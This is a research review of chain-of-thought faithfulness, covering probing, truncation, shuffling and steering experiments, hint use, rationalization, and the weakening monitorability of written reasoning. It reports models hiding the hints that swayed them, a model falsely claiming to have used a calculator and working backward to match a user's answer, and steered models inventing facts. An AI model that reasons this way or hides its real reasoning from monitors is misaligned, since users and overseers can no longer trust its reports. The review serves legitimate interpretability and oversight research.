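But a network can mix two numbers without adding them, so the second check swaps the operation, comparing problems such as B=4+2 with B=4−2. A state that contains B should reflect the sum more strongly than the difference in the first problem, and the difference more strongly in the second. Before the chain, the states reflected the difference more strongly in both. This does not prove that B is absent, because states a few tokens before the model writes B show the same pattern.

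The last check is a clamp, which replaces only the part of the hidden state that encodes B with the corresponding part from another problem. If the second problem has a different B because one operand is different, the directions that encode B overlap with those that encode the operand. Swapping them also swaps part of the copied operand, and the model may then compute a new B from it. Shalev Merin therefore removes the operand's directions from the clamp first. When the model wrote only "b = 5, a = 6", the clamp changed the written sub-answer in 30% of pairs with the operand's directions included, but in only 2% with them removed.

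This low figure is evidence only if the clamp can find values that the model does use. It can do so at the written digit of the sub-answer, where it changed the next result in 81% of pairs, as described earlier. That test is fairly easy, because the position of a written digit is an obvious place to store its value. A harder test used five small transformers trained to compute a value that they never write but need eight tokens later. The clamp found the value in all five.

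### Direct answers without a chain

A value might also sit outside the part of the state that the clamp replaces. For problems that Qwen2.5-7B answers directly, Shalev Merin avoided this risk by replacing the entire hidden states, at every layer, of the five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the position where the model produces its answer. Any sub-answer that the model carries forward on its own would have to pass through these tokens.

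Suppose the first problem is a=4+b with b=2+1, and the second is a=2+b with b=4+1. Both answers are 7. If the five positions carry the value of b, inserting the second problem's states at those positions into the first problem should change the answer to 4 + 5 = 9. This kind of result occurred in 0.3% of 1,000 pairs that differed in the first operand of b, and in 0.2% of 1,000 pairs that differed in the second. When Shalev Merin replaced the states at the operand itself, the predicted answer appeared in 90% and 88% of pairs. The model evidently took the operands from their own positions instead of passing along an already computed value of b.

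The probe predicted the sub-answer from the state at the last token of the question with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. But replacing the whole state at that token never changed the direct answer.

Pairs with equal answers can't show whether the model carries the finished answer forward, so another test used pairs with different answers but the same first number in a's equation. Inserting the states at the five positions produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, and only from layer 20 upwards. The model may therefore begin to form the answer slightly early, but the 8% was below the 10% threshold that Shalev Merin had set in advance for a positive result.

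In these tests, the model doesn't seem to work out the sub-answer in advance and carry it forward when it answers directly, which supports Kudo and colleagues. The tests don't settle what happens before the model writes a chain. The operation swap was inconclusive there, and the position where the question defines B contains such a strong copy of the operand that an early sub-answer would be hard to separate from it. The tests also don't show whether the model forms the sub-answer as a separate step when it answers directly, since it might have memorised the result for each combination of three small numbers. The experiments on this task cover only one of the nine models and one type of problem.

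### Correct answers after wrong steps

Models sometimes reach the right answer despite their own mistakes. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles with strings of random letters. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that builds two intermediate strings and then a final one, and the model has to infer the rule from worked examples.

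The model answered 6,752 of 10,000 puzzles correctly. In about 20% of these, at least one of the two intermediate strings was wrong. Of the 3,248 wrong answers, about 30% came after two correct intermediate strings, so the mistake was in the final step.

The first figure isn't necessarily the share of answers that the model computed without its steps, because there are simpler explanations. The rule builds each string from two earlier ones, which may be strings from the question, so the final string doesn't always depend on both steps. The rule also cuts strings into pieces, and a wrong letter in a discarded piece doesn't affect the final string. Kothapalli and colleagues found that errors in the second step led to more wrong answers than errors in the first, which is expected if the final string depends on the second step more often. They didn't introduce the errors themselves, so the puzzles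 on which the model made mistakes may also differ from the rest in other ways.

A model can have the right value internally even when it writes the wrong one. When Llama-3.2-3B gave wrong answers to Kudo's problems, the probes often found the correct value at an earlier position. In one case B should have been 4, and the probe found a 4 before the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues suspect that the model represents computed digits and digits from the question in similar ways and confused the two. A later step could in principle recover the 4 from the model's internal representation, but whether it does depends on training. The state-tracking network recovered the true state behind a false token only after it had trained on sequences with errors.

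### When models read and when they recompute

The layout of the chain largely determines which source a model uses. Shalev Merin replaced the hidden state at the end of B's equation in the question and checked whether the written B changed. When the chain repeated the equation, as in Kudo's format, the written B never changed in 40 pairs (with the replacement made from layer 12 upwards). When the chain went straight to "b = 5", it changed in 96%. Replacing only the directions that encode the operand had the same effect, so the model took the operand from the question and did the addition while writing. In both layouts, the model copied what it needed from the nearest place it was stated and computed only what had not yet been written.

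A model that can recompute a value may still read the written one. Qwen2.5-7B answered 77.8% of Kudo's problems correctly without any steps, but when given a chain, it read the written B. One reason may be the limited number of layers. In Shalev Merin's direct-answer problems, the operands' positions affected the answer through layer 23 of 28. A model that computed B this way would have few layers left in which to use it, whereas a written B is available from the first layer.

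Models are more likely to recompute a result when the calculation is trivial, as with multiplication by 1. In correct solutions, copying the number and assembling it from written digits always give the same result, and the two differ only after someone changes a digit. A model trained entirely on correct chains can therefore ignore some of its written values without penalty.

Nearly all of these experiments use short arithmetic problems in which each step is necessary and each value appears only a few times. Longer reasoning traces contain more repetition and more steps that don't help reach the answer, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that most steps in the chains they studied had very little causal effect on the answer. Outside arithmetic, a model may also have settled on its answer before writing the first step.

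## Which tasks depend on the written steps

For science and commonsense questions, researchers can rarely calculate what should follow from a false step, so they usually make cruder edits to the chain and check whether the final answer changes. These tests require only a way to replace the reasoning text, not access to the model's activations.

Suppose a model has written "17 + 25 = 42. 42 + 38 = 80. The answer is 80."

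| Test | Text the model receives instead | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 17 + 25 = 42. | Answers at once |
| Error insertion | 17 + 25 = 43. | Continues the chain, or answers at once |
| Paraphrase | Adding 25 to 17 gives 42. | Continues the chain |
| Filler | ... ... ... ... | Answers at once |
| Shuffling | 42 + 38 = 80. 17 + 25 = 42. | Answers at once |
| No chain | (nothing) | Answers at once |

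If editing the written steps changes the model's answer, the edited text mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the steps, may have corrected for the edit, or may have found the answer in a part of the chain that the edit left intact.

### Cutting and altering the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran most of these tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model built by Anthropic. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

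In the truncation test, each chain was cut after every sentence, and the model was asked for its answer at each cut. The score is the area above a curve showing how often these answers matched the one the model gave after the full chain. A score of 0 means the answer was the same wherever the chain was cut. Error insertion was scored the same way.

| Task | Truncation score | Error score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
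|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
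| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets.

Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Error scores were higher than truncation scores on every task. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the model wrote a new continuation each time and could have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

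Paraphrasing the beginning of a chain of thought made almost no difference to accuracy, so the model wasn't relying on information hidden in its exact wording. Replacing the chain with dots didn't improve accuracy over answering directly, so in this model the extra token positions alone didn't help.

How much a chain of thought improved accuracy was a poor guide to how much the answer depended on it. LogiQA had the second-highest truncation score, yet the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The reasoning often changed the answer on LogiQA, but it introduced errors about as often as it corrected them.

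### Larger models and easier problems

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning, so Lanham and colleagues suspect that they couldn't yet use written steps well. Reliance on the steps therefore seems to peak at the size where a model can follow them but still needs them.

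One experiment compared models' answers with and without written steps on sums of 2 to 16 numbers, a task whose difficulty is easy to control. The two answers matched more often for larger models and for easier sums. The same task can therefore require written steps for one model but not for another.

This comparison shows whether a model could have reached the same answer without the chain, but not whether it uses the chain when it has one. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, could solve most of Kudo and colleagues' problems directly, but still read the written sub-answer when there was one.

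### Gains concentrated in calculation

Accuracy gains from reasoning are easier to collect than truncation scores and have been measured on far more tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) compiles 1,218 comparisons between reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

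Their own experiments with 14 models and 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written steps raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, but by little or nothing on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which one benefits from written steps. A model first translated each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program. It then answered directly, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to an external program to execute. In many cases, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Most of the gain came from working through the plan step by step, and the external program usually executed the plan better still. This fits the circuit studies, in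 which written steps store values that the next step needs. A commonsense question may involve several considerations, but it rarely requires the model to carry an exact value from one consideration to the next.

The models in these tests reasoned in response to a prompt. Models trained to reason write much longer chains, often with several attempts at the same problem, which makes the tests harder to interpret.

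### What an intact answer line can hide

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a flaw in many error-insertion tests. Garcia gave models finished GSM8K solutions with errors inserted in the first, middle or last third. With Qwen2.5-3B, errors in the first two thirds did not lower accuracy, but errors in the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. One might conclude that the important calculation happens at the end.

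The last third, however, contained the line "The answer is" followed by the answer. When Garcia removed this line and kept the reasoning, errors in the last third cost only 4 points instead of 76. Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately on 300 problems:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% |
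| Correct | Wrong | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% |

The model mostly copied the last stated answer. Reasoning training didn't prevent this. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces gave almost no correct answers when a wrong answer line followed correct reasoning. Larger models were less affected. Qwen2.5-32B got 94% right in that situation but only 30% from the question alone, so it was probably taking the result from the steps.

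In 60 synthetic problems whose last steps don't restate the answer, the pattern reversed. Errors in the first third, where the solution defines the quantities, cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%. Garcia therefore recommends measuring how well the model does from the question alone, noting where the solution states the answer, and placing errors at every position.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced one step in each reasoning chain with a step of the same length from another problem and left the other steps unchanged. Replacing the step that the study's method had singled out made no measurable difference to accuracy, and replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by only about 2 points. Since the later steps remained, this doesn't show that the model could have written them without the original step. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles about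 invented creatures, where replacing the singled-out step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Each inference there depends closely on earlier ones, and the made-up names give the model few other clues.

Newer experiments try to rule out these other ways of reaching the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step, deletes everything after it, and measures how much the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tests reasoning models by ending the thinking section after each sentence and prompting for the answer. It excludes questions that the model can answer correctly without reasoning, because no step would appear to affect the answer to those questions.

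A model can also detect and correct an error in its written steps. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models sometimes give the right answer after a corrupted chain. This still happens when the experimenters hide the question, especially in larger models. Without the question, a model can't start again, so it must be using the corrupted chain. When corrupting the chain doesn't change the answer, the model may therefore have either ignored the chain or read it carefully.

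### Shuffling a finished rationale

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested how much of a chain's structure a model needs in order to benefit from it. One model writes a complete solution, the rationale. A second model, which may be a copy of the first, then receives the question and the rationale and gives the answer. Before the second model reads the rationale, the experimenters scramble it in one of three ways:

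- They put the sentences in random order.
- They put all the words in random order.
- They cut the text into blocks of n consecutive words and shuffle the blocks, keeping the order within each block.

The experiments used eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The table shows results for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. The MMLU-Pro figures cover 1,500 questions.

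| Rationale | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Two-word blocks shuffled | 75.9% | 49.5% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Five-word blocks shuffled | 81.3% | 65.7% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Complete | 84.2% | 72.3% |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered, even in hard mathematics. To measure how much of the remaining structure short blocks restore, Wang and Wei calculate

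GR(n) = (Acc(n) − Acc(words)) / (Acc(sentences) − Acc(words))

where Acc is the accuracy with blocks of n words, with shuffled words or with shuffled sentences. For three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro, this is (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or 0.63. Two-word blocks give 0.45. In every pairing on MMLU-Pro, blocks of two or three words were enough to recover half the gap. Mathematics often needed five, perhaps because an equation such as "42 + 38 = 80" is itself five words long.

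Several simpler explanations failed:

- **Copying the stated answer.** Removing every sentence that declared the answer cost at most about half a point. Accuracy fell steadily as the experimenters cut more text from the end, so the useful information wasn't concentrated in a final summary.
- **Matching words to the options.** Replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one lowered accuracy, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time.
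- **Any text on the topic.** Wikipedia passages of similar length and subject gave almost no benefit.
- **General tolerance of scrambled text.** When the experimenters shuffled the question instead of the rationale, the model needed much longer blocks.

The first result is consistent with Garcia, because removing an answer line is different from replacing it with a false one. Qwen2.5-3B also stayed at 96% when Garcia removed the line, because the remaining steps contained enough information to work out the answer.

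Wang and Wei also used activation patching on a model reading shuffled words. Inserting the residual stream from a run with three-word blocks recovered most of the difference at layers 4 to 12, but little at later layers. The second and third words of each block contributed more than the first. This would be expected if attention combines each word with the one or two before it, since the first word of a block has lost its preceding neighbour.

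### Why order can matter for writing and not for reading

Wang and Wei's experiment measures what a model gains from reading a rationale that already exists. A model wrote the rationale in the normal order, with every earlier sentence available, and the shuffling came afterwards, when the text already contained the results. In the sum, the model reading the rationale finds "42 + 38 = 80" wherever the sentence stands and doesn't have to calculate 42 again. The experiment can't show whether the model that wrote the rationale needed the 42 to produce the 80.

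Experiments on serial tasks test a model while it is writing, when it has to produce a state that isn't in the text yet. On such tasks, a false state made Zhang and colleagues' network get the next state wrong. The same step can therefore be essential while the model is writing the chain and redundant once the later steps exist.

It also matters whether the steps label their values. A chain such as "B=5, A=6" names each value, so a reader could use the steps in any order. The running parities 1, 1, 0, 1 have no labels, so a reader who received them shuffled couldn't tell which was last. Ordinary prose is closer to the first case, since a sentence usually mentions what its result is about. Wang and Wei didn't test unlabelled states, so their results are little evidence about them.

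### Skipping the thinking section

Reasoning models usually write a long thinking section, with false starts and checks, and then a shorter solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output skip the thinking section by filling it with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished.

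On two collections of formal theorem-proving problems, the model did as well without the thinking section as with it, using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On most contest mathematics and coding problems, the model did worse without it on a single attempt but caught up when it could make many attempts and only one had to be right. Skipping the thinking section also gave better results than normal thinking when both had a small token budget, scoring 51.3 against 28.9 on AMC 2023 contest problems with 700 tokens. That gap is partly due to the budget rule, which cuts off an unfinished thinking section and forces the model to answer.

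The model still wrote a step-by-step solution, so this result doesn't show how well it answers without written steps. It suggests that the search and checking were often unnecessary, though the model may still have used the written solution to do the calculation. Ma and colleagues also found that the model without thinking clearly beat an ordinary Qwen model of the same size on theorem proving, coding and AIME contest problems. Evidently, it could use some of what it learned in reasoning training without the thinking section.

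### What current models solve without writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through the written chain because, as the depth proofs show, a transformer can do only so much in one pass. That amount is growing, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measures it by asking models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested reached only about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. These times estimate difficulty, and a problem can take a student a long time because the idea is hard to find, even if the calculation has few serial steps.

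AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes written reasoning more or less informative. Models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text more accurately, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data instead tend to increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Better text prediction is a central aim of pretraining, so OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve.

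### From load-bearing to decorative

The table ranks task types by how much the tested models depended on their written steps. A stronger model may need the steps less, so the ranking is more likely than the individual figures to hold for other models.

| Type of task | Role of the steps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a state through many updates | Load-bearing | A false previous state cut next-state accuracy to about the level of guessing (Zhang and colleagues) |
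| Long multiplication | Load-bearing, apart from shortcuts such as multiplying by 1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B failed on large factors without steps, and a changed carry altered the product (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Counting letters in a long sequence | Load-bearing | Immediate answers were mostly no better than chance (Xue and colleagues) |
| Deduction about invented creatures | Load-bearing | Replacing one step cost 8.8 points, against almost nothing across all tasks (*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*) |
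| Algebra word problems | Load-bearing in a 2023 model | The chain changed over 60% of answers and added 15 points (Lanham and colleagues) |
| Competition mathematics | Needed to reach the answer, but a reader can use the steps in any order | 11.8% without a rationale, 72.3% with one, 70.8% with its sentences shuffled (Wang and Wei) |
| Logic exam questions | Steps change the answer without improving accuracy | Second-highest truncation score, gain of one point (Lanham and colleagues) |
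| General exam questions | Useful mainly where there is something to calculate | Up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions involving an equals sign (Sprague and colleagues) |
| Commonsense and reading comprehension | Mostly decorative | Little or no gain across 14 models (Sprague and colleagues) |
| Easy school science | Decorative | 96% accuracy with or without steps, and the chain rarely changed an answer (Lanham and colleagues) |

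## When the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

A model that answers easy science questions equally well with and without a chain of thought may have settled on its answer before writing the first step and then produced reasons to fit, which is called post-hoc rationalization. Readers can't detect this from the order of the text, because the model writes the reasoning before the answer either way.

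A model asked whether the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible could detect the mismatch between player and sport while processing the question. It could then write that Messi plays football, that free throws belong to basketball, and that the sentence is therefore implausible. These steps come too late to affect the answer, but they may still correctly describe what led to it. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

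A model may still revise an answer that can be read from its activations early on. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 working out what a line of code prints in Python 3. At the start, a probe on the model's activations favoured the answer that follows Python 2 rules, and the probe's confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

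A chain can also omit something that affected the answer. If a user mentions that an expert favours option B, the model may argue for B without mentioning the expert. This hint may have settled the answer before the model wrote any reasoning, or it may have influenced a judgement partway through a chain that did produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint.

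### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a prompt's wording can bias a model's answer without the model revealing the real source of the bias, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to benchmark questions and measured how often models revealed that they had used them. Models did so in fewer than 20% of samples, according to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

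How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then with a hint towards each option in turn. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept its original answer despite the hint, and aligned if it had already chosen the hinted option without the hint.

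The models followed a hint most often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer. They followed an expert's opinion less often, and a tag in the prompt marking the correct choice least often. The models followed hints least on algebra problems and much more often on commonsense questions, where there is little to calculate.

The experimenters always took the most probable next token, so the answers didn't vary by chance between runs. The models also rarely switched to an option that the hint hadn't named. The hints must therefore have caused most of the switches, although this doesn't show when the answer changed.

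### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalization without planting a hint. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", covering properties such as the length of books and the location of rivers. One question in each pair has the answer yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times with step-by-step reasoning. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

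- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared latitudes and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

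| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |

More thinking wasn't always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information when it had the small budget, but with the large one it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or no.

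Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, so the lowest rates are hard to interpret. The rates of 7% and 13% are too high for this ambiguity to explain. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

Another explanation is that the wording of a question changes which facts the model recalls. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually said the novel *The Great Hunt* had more than 800 pages when asked whether it was longer than *House of Leaves*, but about 600 when the question was reversed. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs had different facts but the same argument, so faulty recall could account for many of them. In 18%, the model kept the facts and switched the argument, which recall can't explain.

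Models also sometimes reach a correct answer that their steps don't support. One problem from the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, is right, but can't have come from that argument. The model is also unlikely to have memorized the answer, because the exam took place after its training data ended.

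### Reading the answer before the first step

Behaviour alone can't show when a model settled on its answer, so researchers have looked for the answer in its activations. Cox and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes/no questions. Using 500 training questions, they recorded the residual stream at the last token before the chain of thought, then averaged it separately for the questions the model went on to answer yes and those it answered no. The difference between the two averages is a direction w, which they used as a probe, scoring each new question by how closely its activation aligns with w.

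They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen yes question scores higher than a randomly chosen no question. Guessing gives 0.5. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Task | AUC before the chain | Accuracy gained by writing a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
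| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

Logical deduction was the task where the probe had the most trouble predicting the answer before the reasoning was written, and also the task where the reasoning helped most. One would expect this if the models work out those answers while writing. But the reasoning helped almost as much on the sports sentences, where the probe did far better.

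The probe predicted Qwen 2.5 7B's final answers on anachronisms perfectly, yet writing a chain of thought raised the model's accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%. The model's direct answers may have leaned too far towards yes or no, which AUC doesn't penalise. The probe may also have detected properties of the question that the chain later used to derive the answer.

Reasoning models show similar early signals. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks. The signal weakened about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was nearly perfect again by the end. The probes' early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

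On multiple-choice questions, how early a model's final answer can be read from its activations depends on the question's difficulty. Boppana and colleagues studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A linear probe on single tokens did little better than chance, so they trained a probe that pools information from all the tokens so far. They also had another model read the chain and judge whether it had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the other model could. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer emerged gradually in the activations and the text at about the same rate. The two rates differed more for GPT-OSS.

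In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. One of these chains went through all the options three times. These chains contained fewer than half as many second thoughts and sudden realisations per step as the others, so the model's expressions of doubt were at least partly genuine. Stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU by 68% while keeping 97% of the accuracy.

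A probe can also predict whether a model will follow a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes detected motivated responses before the model wrote its chain of thought, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. This was about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain.

In one setting with Qwen3-8B, a probe at layer 20 recovered the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the chain, near-chance accuracy in the middle and 95% accuracy at the end, even though the chain never mentioned the hint. The model may use the hint again as it approaches its answer. However, the probes could usually recover the hinted option even when the model did not choose it, and Mirtaheri and Belkin haven't tested whether the features the probes detect play any causal role.

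### Pushing the early answer

Steering tests whether the direction a probe has found affects the answer. The experimenter adds a multiple of it to the residual stream x while the model writes:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the answer towards yes, a negative one pushes it towards no, and the size of α sets the strength of the push. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token after the prompt. As a control, they used random directions of the same length at right angles to w.

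Steering along w flipped more answers than the control for every model and task. The control also flipped answers, approaching 50% at high strengths, because a model too disrupted to reason guesses between yes and no. In the two largest models, the control had much less effect, while steering along w still worked.

The written reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. When steered towards yes on a sports question, one model wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed true, but the conclusion no longer followed from them. Cox and colleagues take these cases as evidence that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning. However, they kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so the steering may have affected the answer tokens directly.

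Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed models towards or away from calling a tool. The table shows how often the strongest push reversed the choice on the When2Call benchmark:

| Model | Towards a tool call | Away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 29% | 18% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 21% | 11% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task reversed no choices. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered toward calling a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which Qwen had switched to calling a tool, and in 53 of these they judged that it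 had invented facts, settings or user wishes.

Steering worked better when Qwen reasoned before answering, which suggests that the chain has some effect on the answer. Steering may work better in this case because a longer text gives it more places to act, and each sentence it distorts becomes input for the next. The chain would then help to change the answer, even though the reasons in it are invented.

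### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's production models generated individual reasoning steps. They trained a substitute for its MLPs, with 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they graphed which features activate which others in producing the next token. To check a graph, they suppressed features in the original model and observed the effect on its output.

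When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did a real calculation, computing the square root of 64. When the user suggested different answers, the model's final answer was always correct, though it sometimes reconsidered first.

The model can't directly calculate the cosine of 23423. In one response, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and gave a number. The attribution graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was guessing, but can't rule out a computation that their method misses.

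**One worked backward.** In the third case, the model needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5. The user said that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The hint shaped the intermediate step as follows:

1. The model fetched the 4 from the user's message.
2. It fetched the 5 from the question and from its own words, "Multiplying this by 5".
3. Features for dividing by 5 combined the two into 4 / 5 = 0.8.
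4. These activated features that promote the digit 8, and the model wrote a value beginning with 0.8 as the cosine.

To a reader, the written reasoning looks like a cosine calculation followed by a multiplication that happens to confirm the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning ended at the new one.

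A rationalized step can therefore still affect the final answer. Once the model has written 0.8, it can multiply this by 5 to get its answer, so changing the written number might well change the result. The step is misleading because the model chose 0.8 to fit an answer it already had.

The graphs don't explain why the model attended to the hint, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose these three cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind of reasoning is.

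### Interventions that could settle the matter

As with the arithmetic sub-answers, a probe that predicts the final answer may only be picking up information in the question. The prompts in When2Call list the available tools, and the list can be empty. A probe could predict many of the decisions just by detecting that nothing on the list fits. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends training a second classifier on surface features of the prompt, such as its length and keywords, and counting only the probe's improvement over that classifier. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes could identify the type of a case more accurately before the reasoning than after it, and attributes the early result to understanding the input.

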